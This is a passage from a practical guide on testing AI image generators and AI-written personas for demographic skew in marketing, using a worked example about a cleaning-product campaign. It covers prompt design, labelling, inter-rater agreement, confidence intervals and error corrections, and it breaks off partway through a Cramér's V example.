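The people in the pictures may have a different view again. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, Canva and two US universities, describes work with three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the US. Each organisation had collected 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to appear. Blind people in Kenya wanted braille displays to look right and pictures to show blind students in education and at work, neither of which can be checked by counting the blind people in the pictures. One representative of each organisation then rated the generated pictures, so the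 ratings depend on how well that person could speak for the other members.

For most campaigns, pictures of customers are best compared mainly with the intended customers, with figures for the national population reported alongside. If the two groups differ a lot, someone in the company should be able to explain why. For occupations, workforce figures are a reasonable starting point, and the brand could perhaps set a minimum share for groups the occupation has kept out. Equal shares for each group are most useful where no suitable statistics exist.

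The tester also needs a rule for how far the results may differ from the reference. Smith and colleagues found that many studies give a target but no limit on how far from it a generator may be. That is acceptable for exploring a model's defaults, but not for declaring a model fair or approving it for use. Tidewell's rule of 10 percentage points is too loose for small groups, because it would pass a set of pictures with nobody from a group that makes up 4% of the reference. For small groups, a rule such as "at least half the reference share" works better. It would require at least 4 of Tidewell's 200 pictures to show someone from that group.

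### Four kinds of prompt

A *probe prompt* is a prompt that a tester runs many times to reveal a model's defaults, not to get a usable picture. Testing a marketing campaign takes several kinds of probe prompt.

**Neutral probes**, such as "a person", give the generator as little information as possible. They are useful for comparing products, or two versions of one product, because anyone can repeat them. They are less useful for predicting what a campaign will look like, since real briefs include details such as kitchens, moods and activities that can change who appears.

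Mucher and colleagues added a long instruction to each prompt, asking for one person facing the camera in the style of an ID photo, with a neutral expression and a clean background. This makes faces easier to label but removes most of the setting, so the instruction is unsuitable for prompts meant to test a whole scene.

**Campaign briefs** are real prompts from the team's files, with only the words that state the customer's identity, such as "mum", removed. A colleague who doesn't know the purpose of the test can then check whether each one still suggests a particular sort of person. These prompts cover situations that lists of occupations leave out. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts to study everyday activities, objects and settings.

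**Role and status prompts** name a position in society, such as "a homeowner" or "a cleaner". They should cover both high and low status, and the tester should report results for each separately. Nizam and Davis generated headshots for 30 occupations with a photorealistic version of Stable Diffusion. People with the two darkest of six skin types made up under 2% of those shown in high-status jobs, 18% in middling ones and over 48% in low-status ones. Pooling the results gives about 23%, which hides the fact that the generator drew almost no dark-skinned doctors or judges. The model is old, but pooling would hide the same pattern in a new one.

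**Matched pairs** are prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "a 30-year-old woman cleaning a kitchen" and "a 70-year-old woman cleaning a kitchen". Testers use them to find stereotyped portrayal, which counts can miss. They compare the clothes, room, objects and what the person is doing. If the older woman always has a dated kitchen and an apron, the generator has changed more than her age. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that they didn't check for this when they added descriptions of people to their prompts.

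Everything else in a pair must stay the same, including small words. In tests on cars and sofas, *When Cars Have Stereotypes* reports that replacing "for" with "targeted at" made the products for each group 6.6% more uniform, while replacing it with "designed for" reduced the differences between groups by 10.6%. A tester who wrote "for men" in one prompt and "designed for women" in the other couldn't tell whether the group or the wording had changed the results.

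A pair of prompts can also leave other attributes unspecified. If the prompts are "a person cleaning a kitchen" and "a wheelchair user cleaning a kitchen", earlier tests suggest the second may produce much older people. That age difference is a useful finding, but any difference in clothing could then reflect either age or disability. Stating the same age and gender in both prompts helps separate the effect of disability from that of age.

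Testers can choose which features to compare without knowing which prompt produced which picture, so that they don't notice only the stereotypes they expect. For the object audit, the researchers showed a model a mix of pictures without group labels and asked it which features varied.

### A sample set for one campaign

Tidewell's campaign shows people cleaning up at home. Its test set might look like this:

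| | Kind | Prompt | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral | A person, photorealistic | National adult population |
| 2 | Neutral | Someone, photorealistic | National adult population |
| 3 | Brief | Someone wiping a kitchen worktop after dinner, warm evening light, photograph | Intended customers |
| 4 | Brief | A customer cleaning up in the kitchen after an evening meal, warm light, photograph | Intended customers |
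| 5 | Brief | A household tidying up together after a birthday party, photograph | National household types |
| 6 | Role | A homeowner in a living room, photograph | National figures for homeowners |
| 7 | Role | A tenant in a living room, photograph | National figures for tenants |
| 8 | Role | A cleaner at work in an office, photograph | Workforce figures |
| 9 | Pair | A 30-year-old woman cleaning a kitchen, photograph | Base for 10 to 12 |
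| 10 | Pair | A 70-year-old woman cleaning a kitchen, photograph | Prompt 9 |
| 11 | Pair | A 30-year-old man cleaning a kitchen, photograph | Prompt 9 |
| 12 | Pair | A 30-year-old woman who uses a wheelchair cleaning a kitchen, photograph | Prompt 9 |
| 13 | Pair | A bottle of cleaning spray for women, no people, photograph | Prompt 14 |
| 14 | Pair | A bottle of cleaning spray for men, no people, photograph | Prompt 13 |

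Prompts 6 and 7 each have their own statistics, and comparing them shows whether the generator gives tenants a shabbier room. Only prompt 5 can reveal a default household type, such as two parents with two children. A full test would add more wordings of the briefs and roles and run every prompt enough times to give a useful count.

### Running the set

The tester should use several wordings, because GPT Image 1.5's result reversed for "someone", and should report the result for each wording as well as the average. The prompts should be in the language the team uses, since language can also affect the results. According to the German science news service idw, researchers found that switching from French to Spanish prompts substantially increased gender bias, although both languages distinguish male and female job titles in the same way.

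The tester should use the team's own product, account type and settings. Balestri kept the default settings, fixed only the picture size and let the random seeds vary, as they would for an ordinary user. Reusing one seed for every picture would make the output look more uniform than it is. In a chat app, each request needs a new conversation, because asking for "another one" may lead the model to draw someone different, which would make the product seem more varied than it is. Location can matter, as with Firefly, and a VPN can make a tester appear to be in another country.

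Every picture needs a record of its model version and date. If the supplier updates the product halfway through a test and the share of women falls from 80% to 40%, pooling two equal batches would give 60%, which describes neither version. Without dates, testers couldn't separate the batches afterwards.

Testers should keep every output, including the ugly ones. If 30 of 100 pictures show an older customer and a designer deletes 20 pictures as unattractive, 12 of them showing older people, the older share falls to 22.5% (18 of 80). The test then measures the designer's taste as well as the generator. Testers should keep separate counts of pictures with no visible face, pictures that ignore the prompt, and refusals. There can be good reasons to remove pictures. The researchers who worked with the disability organisations took out pictures with deformed bodies before anyone from those organisations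 saw them. They also acknowledge that their scoring software may be unreliable on such pictures.

A company has to choose its comparison before anyone looks at the results. A Tidewell manager who saw the counts first could choose current customers, the only row of the table that passes for both gender and age, and might sincerely think it was the natural choice. Richter and colleagues publicly registered their study plan in advance. A company can get much of the same protection by sending a dated page to someone outside the team before generating the first picture. The page should list the prompts, the number of pictures for each, the categories, the reference figures with their source and year, and the pass rule. The team can still try other comparisons later, as long as it reports that they were added later.

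## Labelling and counting the people in the images

People or software must label who appears in each image, and any labelling mistakes carry through to every percentage calculated from those labels. A tester who reports that 12% of customers look over 50 should know how often the labels are wrong and how much the figure could vary by chance.

### What a picture can show

The people in generated pictures don't exist, so they have no real age, ethnicity or gender identity, and a label can only record how they look to a viewer. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) notes that nobody can judge gender or racial identity from appearance alone. Its raters could therefore answer "Other" or "Can't answer", and each label was the majority answer from three people. A column heading such as "perceived gender" reminds readers of this limit.

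Religion, sexual orientation, nationality and many disabilities have no reliable visible sign. A headscarf may suggest a religion, for example, but many believers wear nothing that identifies theirs. The tester should leave out columns for these attributes, or count a visible sign and name the column after it ("wears a hearing aid").

Income is a borderline case for labelling. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), two coders labelled the people in 100 videos from OpenAI's Sora 2. They always agreed about gender, but agreed so poorly about social class that the researchers dropped it from the analysis.

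People and software can also disagree when they judge a whole scene. Dai and colleagues had people and two models rate how stereotyped pictures looked. The human and model ratings correlated at 0.84 for pictures about race, gender, profession and age, but only at 0.51 or 0.60, depending on the model, for other subjects. People gave one picture, from a scene about a woman in a home office with hunting trophies, an average stereotyping score of 0.42, while both models gave it 4.

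### How far two people agree

Two people should label the same pictures without seeing each other's answers. The percentage of pictures on which they agree is easy to calculate, but it flatters them when most pictures have the same label. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders decide whether the person in each of 100 pictures looks over 50. Both say yes to 8 pictures and no to 82, so they agree on 90%. They disagree on the other 10, with each coder saying yes to five of them. Each coder therefore said yes to 13 pictures in total, and two people guessing at that rate would agree 77.4% of the time (0.13² + 0.87²). Kappa is (0.90 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or 0.56. If half the pictures had shown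 older people, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

This happens often with generated people because so many of them look young. The two coders of the Sora videos agreed on age 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 because 88% of the figures were placed in the 20–30 band. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) warns of the same effect. It helps to check agreement on the rare group separately. In the invented example, at least one coder thought the person looked over 50 in 18 pictures, but both thought so in only 8 of them.

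On a widely used scale, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These terms are conventions, and coders with a "substantial" kappa can still disagree about many pictures. Equivalent measures, such as Fleiss' kappa, exist for three or more coders. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), four people labelled occupation images from DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4. Their kappa was 0.82 for gender, 0.74 for race, and 0.88 for whether the picture matched a known stereotype of the job.

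Race is usually the hardest of the common labels to assign, as Girrbach and colleagues found with the LAION images. Kappa was 0.654 between two people and averaged 0.638 between a person and the classifier. The classifier could hardly have done better, because it could only be judged against people who disagreed with each other. Even the figure of 0.654 may be too high, because the researchers chose the pictures using the classifier's labels. They give this as the reason their two people agreed more than those in other studies.

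Both the human labellers and the classifier had trouble telling white, Latino and Middle Eastern people apart, and telling East Asian people from Southeast Asian people. The classifier also chose "unclear" more often than the human labellers did, which the researchers preferred to a confident guess.

Generated faces can be similarly hard to label. Wei and colleagues showed 19 people 300 faces from prompts that named a race. The raters' answers matched the prompt for 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of white faces. But they labelled Middle Eastern faces "Indian" more often than "Middle Eastern", and were about as likely to call a Latino face Middle Eastern as Latino. The researchers merged Indian, Middle Eastern and Latino into "Others". This makes the counts more consistent, but a brand whose customers are mostly Indian couldn't use them to tell how often its images show Indian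 people.

### Software as a labeller

A *face classifier* finds a face and assigns it a gender, an age band and sometimes a race. A *vision-language model* answers questions about the whole picture, so it can also describe the room or the activity. CLIP, the program that matches images to text, can label a picture by choosing the description that fits best.

Two recent tests used generated images. Wei and colleagues tried three face classifiers on 40,000 images and took the gender, race and age named in the prompt as the right answer. *BiasIG* compared several programs with the judgements of ten trained annotators on 1,000 images. These were the shares of correct labels:

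| Images tested | Labeller | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | FairFace | 99% | 88% | 71% |
| 40,000 | DeepFace | 81% | 80% | 37% |
| 40,000 | InsightFace | 78% | No race label | 40% |
| 1,000 | CLIP | 87% | 71% | 38% |
| 1,000 | InternVL, a vision-language model | 100% | 74% | 82% |
| 1,000 | InternVL after extra training on faces | 100% | 99% | 95% |

The age figures in the first test mix the generator's errors with the classifier's. If a prompt asks for a teenager and the generator draws someone who looks 25, a classifier that labels the image "20 to 39" counts as wrong. Wei and colleagues found that generated teenagers and young adults often looked the same. Most of FairFace's age errors put people in a neighbouring age band, and it recognised people over 60 comparatively well.

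Balestri used DeepFace to label gender, race and age. Labelling errors can't easily explain why the images for one product showed mostly women and those for the other mostly men, because a labeller that errs equally on both products usually makes the difference between them look smaller. The average ages are much less reliable than this gender difference.

Accuracy also depends on the test. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used 1,832 generated faces and four racial groups. DeepFace labelled gender correctly 93% of the time, and CLIP labelled race correctly 95% of the time. CLIP's accuracy on race was lower in two other studies, at 85% in *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) and 71% in *BiasIG*. A tester therefore can't assume that an accuracy figure from another study holds for their own images, such as pictures of people cleaning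 kitchens.

Vision-language models can agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other. Mucher and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to place each person in one of five racial categories, and two of the researchers labelled 300 of the same images. Kappa was 0.786 between the researchers and averaged 0.715 between them and Gemini. But for the Hispanic category, agreement among all three was 0.463. Gemini tended to choose "Hispanic" for people whom the researchers considered white, so a surplus of Hispanic people in the results could come partly from Gemini's labelling.

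Discarding images in which software finds no face can also skew the result. Wei and colleagues discarded and replaced such images, which removed almost none of the "happy" images but 29% of Wan2.1's "fearful" ones, and several generators often drew frightened people with their hands over their faces. Those may be the pictures that matter in an advertisement for a headache remedy. Girrbach and colleagues ignored anyone whose bounding box was less than 30 pixels on a side, because below that size software no longer reliably matched people's judgements of gender.

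For a few hundred pictures, two people are a better choice than software. Wei's raters needed about 15 minutes to judge 300 faces for race, so time is rarely a good reason to skip the human check. For thousands of pictures, software is reasonable if two people also label a sample. The sample should include extra pictures from any rare group, because otherwise it will be hard to tell how well the software recognises that group.

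### Measuring skin tone

Counting people by race misses differences in skin tone. Mucher and colleagues measured skin lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Among people labelled Black, it averaged 31.5 in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and 50.1 in images from Imagen 4 Fast, although some of the gap could come from darker lighting.

Balestri's procedure is meant to remove the effect of lighting before measuring skin colour. It uses CIELAB, which describes colour with three numbers: lightness (L*), a scale from green to red (a*) and a scale from blue to yellow (b*).

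1. Software evens out the contrast in the lightness channel, then blends the result equally with the original picture to limit distortion.
2. It takes the brightest pixels in the background as white and shifts the colours of the whole picture to match. It ignores the face in this step, so that it doesn't "correct" warm skin towards grey.
3. It finds the largest face and turns it upright.
4. It marks out the skin, using 468 points on the face. The mask covers the cheeks, jaw, nose and forehead and leaves out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth.
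5. It sorts the skin pixels into four groups of similar colour. Starting with the largest group, it adds groups until they hold at least 36% of the pixels, then averages their colours. This reduces the influence of glare and deep shadow.
6. It finds the nearest reference colour on each of three skin-tone scales.

The Monk and PERLA skin-tone scales are easy to mix up because higher numbers mean darker skin on Monk but lighter skin on the eleven-step PERLA scale. A dermatologist devised the six-type Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, and it separates light tones more finely than dark ones. The Fitzpatrick types are ordered categories, so a tester should report the share of people in each type rather than an average.

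In the last step, "nearest" can mean the straight-line distance between two colours:

distance = √(difference in L*² + difference in a*² + difference in b*²)

Suppose the measured skin colour is (70, 12, 20) and two neighbouring reference colours are (74, 8, 16) and (64, 10, 24), all invented values. The distances are 6.9 and 7.5, so the lighter reference is the closer match. If a shadow lowers the skin's lightness by two points, to 68, the distances become 8.2 and 6.0, and the same person is labelled one step darker. Balestri's paper gives this formula in one place and a more complex one, CIEDE2000, in another. The two can disagree about borderline cases, so anyone repeating the work should check which one the published code uses.

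The correction in step 2 depends on the background containing something white. In a kitchen with cream walls and a warm lamp, the brightest pixels may be yellow, and treating them as white would make the skin look cooler than intended. Balestri checked the corrected pictures by eye and found that most, but not all, looked more consistent. Experiments cited in the paper found that lighting, camera and background can shift apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale.

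Make-up probably made the skin of Nano Banana's women measure darker, and its effect is harder to remove. The mask leaves out lipstick and eye shadow, but it includes the cheeks, where blusher and contouring are applied. Measuring only the forehead would probably avoid most of the blusher but include more shadow from hair.

For a campaign, two people are usually enough to label skin tone if they see the Monk colours beside each picture on the same screen. They can record a step from 1 to 10 and then report the results in bands, such as 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10, so that a disagreement of one step seldom changes the result.

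### Shares and the margin for chance

Each share should appear next to the number of people the coders couldn't label, who don't count towards it. Even with perfect labels, another 100 pictures from the same prompt would give a slightly different share. The Wilson interval gives a range of true shares that fit the result:

limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of people counted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If 12 of 100 people look over 50, the interval runs from 7.0% to 19.8%. A target of 35% is far outside that range, so the generator has missed the target and chance is not a plausible explanation. Counting four times as many people roughly halves the width of the interval. If 48 of 400 people look over 50, which is also 12%, it runs from 9.2% to 15.6%.

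The interval also shows how safe a pass is. Women made up 62% of the people in Tidewell's pictures (124 of 200), which passed because it was within 10 points of the 55% among its intended customers. But the interval runs from 55.1% to 68.4%, and anything above 65% would fail, so Tidewell needs more pictures before it can call the pass safe.

The earlier calculation of the chance that three pictures all show men works for any group. If a group's true share is 13%, the probability that a set of n pictures, each showing one person, omits it is 0.87ⁿ. That is 57% for four pictures and 6% for 20. A 95% chance of seeing at least one person from the group requires 22 pictures, or 74 if the group's share is 4%.

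### Correcting for labelling errors

Labelling errors don't simply cancel out. When a group is rare, even a small error rate among everyone else can add many false members to it. The correction needs two figures from a sample that people have checked. *Sensitivity* is the share of the group's members that the labeller recognises. *Specificity* is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves out. If q is the observed share, the corrected share is:

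p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed share of 12%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the corrected share is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. In a set of 1,000 pictures, that would mean 93 show someone over 50. The labeller would correctly identify about 75 of them, but would also put about 45 of the 907 younger people in the older group, so more than a third of the 120 customers labelled as over 50 would be younger.

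Applying the same formula to both ends of the interval turns 7.0–19.8% into 2.7–19.7%. The corrected interval is still too narrow, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. If the 80% sensitivity came from recognising 16 of 20 older people, its interval is 58% to 92%. If the observed share is below the false-alarm rate, here 5%, the formula gives a negative number, which means this labeller can't measure a group that small.

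The formula also assumes that the labeller makes errors at the same rate across the pictures. Wei and colleagues' attractiveness software mislabelled 23% of women's faces but 9% of men's. Anyone comparing two groups, or two prompts that produce different people, should check the error rate for each.

### Comparing whole distributions

A single share can't describe a set with several age bands. Suppose the 100 people divide like this:

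| Perceived age | Pictures | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 48 | 25 |
| 30 to 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Over 50 | 12 | 35 |

The chi-square test asks whether chance could plausibly produce a gap this large. For each band, the tester squares the difference between the observed and expected counts, divides by the expected count, and adds the results:

chi-square = 23²/25 + 0²/40 + 23²/35 = 36.3

With three categories, a result above 5.99 would occur less than 5% of the time if the generator matched the reference. The test becomes unreliable when an expected count falls below about 5, so very small groups may have to be merged.

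For the same percentage gap, the chi-square statistic grows with the number of pictures, so it doesn't measure how much the gap matters. Among Wei and colleagues' 1,000 faces per generator, women made up 46% of those from Kolors and 47% of those from Wan2.1. Kolors differed significantly from the world share of just under 50% (p = 0.026), but Wan2.1 didn't (p = 0.11). That difference in significance isn't a good reason for a marketing team to choose one generator over the other.

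*Total variation distance* measures how far the shares in the pictures are from the shares in the reference. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. Here it is ½ × (0.23 + 0 + 0.23) = 0.23, so 23 of the 100 pictures would have to change band to match the reference. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to explain to a client.

The distance doesn't show which groups are missing. Mucher and colleagues found nearly the same average distance from US census figures for Flux Schnell (0.310) and Imagen 4 Fast (0.312), yet Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more, so a report should give the individual shares as well as the distance. Some studies use Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, but it has no upper limit and can become very large when a category is nearly empty, which makes it a poor choice for generators that produce almost no old people.

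### Combinations and repeated tests

Combinations of attributes need their own count, as the scarcity of young Black women showed. Suppose only 6 of Tidewell's 28 older customers are women. Women make up 62% of the whole set, so if age and gender were unrelated, about 17 of the 28 would be women.

Wei and colleagues sorted faces by two genders, four racial groups and three age groups, which makes 24 combinations. On average across generators, 16.5 of these each made up less than 1% of the faces. None of the 8,000 faces from the plain prompt was an old Black woman. A set of 200 pictures would average about eight per combination, too few for most comparisons, so it is better to choose two or three combinations in advance.

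Pictures of groups need a further check, because a set can be balanced overall while the people within each picture look alike. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* includes a correction method that brought the racial mix of the whole set closest to even but reduced the mix within pictures to well below the uncorrected generator's. A campaign showing an all-white family, an all-Black family and an all-Asian family would have the same problem.

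Each extra comparison increases the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025 to be significant. With the same correction for 24 tests, Kolors' gender result would no longer be significant.

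Bonferroni is strict and can hide real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which the Sora researchers used, instead limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the results it accepts:

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply each rank by 0.05 and divide by the number of tests, to get that rank's limit.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and accept it and every smaller one.

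For p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.041 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three results count as significant under this method, but only the first would under Bonferroni.

### Pictures from the same prompt

All the intervals so far assume that each picture is a separate piece of evidence. Pictures from one prompt tend to resemble each other, so 20 more from that prompt add less information than 20 from new prompts.

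In Balestri's figures for GPT Image 1.5, the margin of error depends heavily on whether images or prompt wordings are counted as the observations. Women appeared in 29% of 1,600 images, and the ordinary formula gives a margin of about 2 points. That margin is right only for the four wordings tested, used in equal numbers. An estimate for neutral wordings in general has only four observations, with shares from 0.8% to 72.5%. A standard calculation on those four gives a margin of about 52 points, which is too wide to be useful.

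A rough correction uses the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (pictures per prompt − 1) × ρ

ρ (rho) measures how alike pictures from the same prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical labels). Suppose Tidewell's 200 pictures came from ten prompts, 20 pictures each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is then 4.8, so the set gives about as much information as 42 independent pictures. The 28 older customers make up 14% of the set, and the interval around that share widens from 9.9–19.5% to 6.5–27.6%. Shares from 20% to 40% pass the comparison with the intended customers. The original interval falls entirely below that range, which is a clear failure, but the wider one overlaps it, so the result is inconclusive.

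Using 40 briefs with five pictures each would cut the design effect to 1.8, making the same 200 pictures equivalent to about 111 independent ones. Statistical software can estimate ρ from the labels. Another option is to draw whole briefs at random many times, allowing repeats, and see how much the share varies. People in the same picture aren't independent either, so they need the same treatment.

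### A coding sheet

To catch stereotyped portrayal, the sheet also needs to record what each person is doing and where. This version has one row per person and would suit Tidewell's campaign:

| Field | What the coder enters |
|---|---|
| Picture | File name, prompt number, model version, date |
| Visibility | Face visible, face hidden, only part of the body, too small to judge |
| Perceived gender | Woman, man, other, can't tell |
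| Perceived age | Under 18, 18–29, 30–44, 45–59, 60 or over, can't tell |
| Skin tone | Monk step 1 to 10, can't tell |
| Visible aid | Wheelchair, cane, hearing aid, other, none |
| Prominence | Main person, equal with others, background |
| Role | Customer, paid worker, helper, person receiving help, bystander |
| Activity | Cleaning, cooking, talking, sitting, other |
| Setting | Room or place, and whether it looks modern, dated or neither |
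| Company | Alone, with others |
| Expression | Positive, neutral, negative, not visible |

Coders should record what they can see, such as "sitting, alone", rather than an interpretation, such as "lonely". The Sora researchers gave their coders the same rule and had them watch each video three times, first for an overall impression, then to code it, and finally to check the codes.

Fixed lists work better than free description. The two Sora coders wrote down whatever objects they noticed, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.93 for mugs but 0.29 for sweatshirts and similar tops, apparently because one coder listed everyday items more thoroughly. If dated kitchen cupboards matter to the test, the coding sheet should have an entry for them for every picture.

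The coders can practise on about 30 pictures from outside the test and agree on what "dated" means. They then work separately, and the tester calculates kappa for each field before the coders discuss disagreements. A field with a low kappa needs a clearer definition or fewer options, and if neither helps, the tester should drop it from the results.

The last step is to compare the fields between groups. Tidewell's completed sheet might give these invented figures:

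| | Under 60 (172 people) | 60 or over (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 138 (80%) | 9 (32%) |
| Sitting | 17 (10%) | 15 (54%) |
| In a dated room | 14 (8%) | 16 (57%) |

Twenty-eight people is a small group, but the upper end of the interval for the 32% is 51%, well below 80%. Tidewell should check that the 28 don't nearly all come from one brief before relying on this comparison. If they don't, generating more older customers from the same briefs would bring the company closer to its age target, but most of the added people would be sitting in dated kitchens.

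## Testing AI-written personas

A skew in AI-written personas causes different problems depending on how a team uses them. A persona may be a planning sketch, such as "Sarah, 34, a marketing manager", or one of hundreds in a simulated survey, where a model answers questions as each persona and the team reports the percentages.

A skewed sketch narrows what the team considers. If none of Tidewell's personas has arthritis, nobody may ask whether customers can squeeze the trigger on its spray bottle. A colleague who knows the customers can still read the sketch and object to it. Skew is harder to catch in a set of 500 personas, because the team is unlikely to read them all and may mistake the resulting percentages for market research.

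Suppose 60% of Tidewell's customers under 60 would pay extra for a refillable bottle, but only 20% of those aged 60 or over would. If 30% of customers are 60 or over, 48% of all customers would pay extra. If only 5% of the personas are 60 or over, the simulated survey gives 58%, even if the personas in each age group answer exactly as real customers of that age would. The model's answers may also be wrong, and fixing the mix of personas won't correct them.

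### Who the models invent

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues tested which details models add when they know only someone's personality. For *The Personality Trap* (2026), they gave five language models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked for a description of the person behind each set. The models had to supply eight attributes, including age, race and home city. These are the average shares over ten runs:

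| Model | Women | White | Christian | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 89% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 99% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 99% | 61% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 76% | 33% |

The invented people had an average age of 28 to 32, and none was Muslim or Jewish. Most lived in large US cities, and they tended to work in fields such as finance, technology and design.

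We can't check these figures against a correct mix, because GPT-4o invented the questionnaire answers while imitating a group that was 79% women, with an average age of about 19. But all five models, none of which is current, received the same answers, so the range from 0% to 91% women must come from the models.

Personality also affected the personas' demographics. When Amidei and colleagues altered the answers to give the highest score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour, the share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude. The researchers know of no evidence for such a link in real people. A brief that asks for a "rebellious" customer might therefore also change the customer's demographics.

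A large collection of personas can have similar defaults. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes a bank of 743,010 personas from 177 countries, built to make chatbot training data more varied. The researchers say the personas are younger, more educated and more at ease with technology than a representative population. They range in age from 18 to 80, with an average of 39.6, and only 7.9% have low digital fluency. Gender is almost evenly split because the researchers balanced it.

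The bank had also passed a quality check in which another model scored nearly every persona for realism, coherence and stereotypes, and kept about 95% of them. A check like this can reject implausible personas, but it can't detect that the bank has too many plausible students and software developers.

Marketing collections have the same problem. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) presents just over a million invented buyers, of whom 52.9% are women, 44.2% men and 2.9% non-binary. The paper warns that this split is "model-shaped" and not representative, though it looks realistic enough to be mistaken for a population figure.

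### How opinions shift as the model writes more

A persona can start with accurate demographics and still give unrealistic answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas of Americans with six open models. They compared four kinds, each with more model-written content than the last:

1. **Sampled.** The researchers drew age, sex, race and state from census data that records how these attributes occur together. No language model was involved.
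2. **With measurable facts.** A model added details such as income, education and occupation, choosing from the census's own categories.
3. **With opinions and tastes.** A model also added attributes such as political affiliation and leisure preferences in its own words.
4. **Free-form.** A model wrote a full description from the sampled basics.

A model then answered questions as each persona. In a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, the sampled personas came closest to the real vote. The result shifted toward the Democrats as the models wrote more of the persona. With free-form personas from Llama 3.1 70B, the Democrats won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted toward the Democrats, even though the real results were probably in the models' training data. Instructions to be neutral made little difference.

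Elections could be a special case, so the researchers also used 500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, for which they had real Americans' answers. They report that model-written content again increased the bias, though the effect varied by topic.

Another 20 questions covered subjects such as shopping and entertainment. As the models wrote more of each persona, more personas chose an environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one without green features, more chose *La La Land* over *Transformers*, and more considered a liberal arts degree more valuable than one in science or engineering. Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to these questions, so the results can't show which kind of persona was most accurate. But a carmaker should worry if its forecast for a green model depends on how much of each persona a language model wrote.

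The tone of the descriptions may explain part of the drift. Free-form personas were more positive, with frequent words such as "love", "proud" and "community". They also included little about hardship, and someone with no money worries can more easily afford the more expensive car.

Longer, model-written personas did better in *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026), which gave each persona a life story of several paragraphs and matched the personas to the demographics of real survey respondents. On a Pew survey about food and biomedical issues, the distance between simulated and real answers (0 means identical) was about 0.15 with life stories and 0.25 with short lists of demographic facts. The human baseline was 0.06. Life stories also did better than the short lists on two other surveys, but did not reach the human baseline on any of the three.

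The two studies may disagree because their text came from different kinds of models. The life stories in *Anamnesis* came from base models, which haven't had the later tuning that makes a chat assistant helpful and agreeable. Li and colleagues used tuned models, as most marketing teams do. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

### Running the test

The test has six steps:

1. Take one brief and the team's usual persona template, and generate about 200 personas, each in a new conversation.
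2. Extract the attributes into a table with one row per persona, and allow "not stated" as an entry.
3. Merge different wordings of the same thing, such as "high school" and "secondary school".
4. Compare each attribute separately with its reference figures.
5. Compare pairs of attributes, then a few larger combinations chosen in advance.
6. Read a sample of the full texts for flattening, which means that members of a group are more alike than they are in life.

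A language model can do the second step, but it may guess when it should write "not stated", for example by recording a nurse called Sam as a woman. A person should check a sample of the rows against the original texts.

*When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) describes the closest published procedure. It collected 10,000 personas from each of 12 models, put their attributes into tables and measured how strongly the attributes were related. Two parts of the procedure don't suit a marketing team's test. The study asked for 20 "diverse user profiles" at a time, which invites the model to vary them, while a team that requests one persona at a time gives no such instruction. The study also removed duplicates to make the models easier to compare, but if 60 of Tidewell's 200 personas are the same Sarah, that repetition is the most important result.

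Merging categories can also hide a skew. The researchers grouped nurses and doctors under "healthcare", which could look balanced even if all the nurses were women and all the doctors men. They kept the original job titles so that anyone could look more closely.

For the fifth step, Cao and colleagues used Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two attributes are related:

V = √(chi-square / (n × m))

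Here n is the number of personas. To find m, take whichever attribute has fewer categories and subtract one from its number of categories. V is 0 if the attributes are unrelated and 1 if the link is as strong as possible. Suppose Tidewell's 200 personas all have jobs:

| | Part-time | Full-time |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | 60 |
| Men | 10 | 90 |

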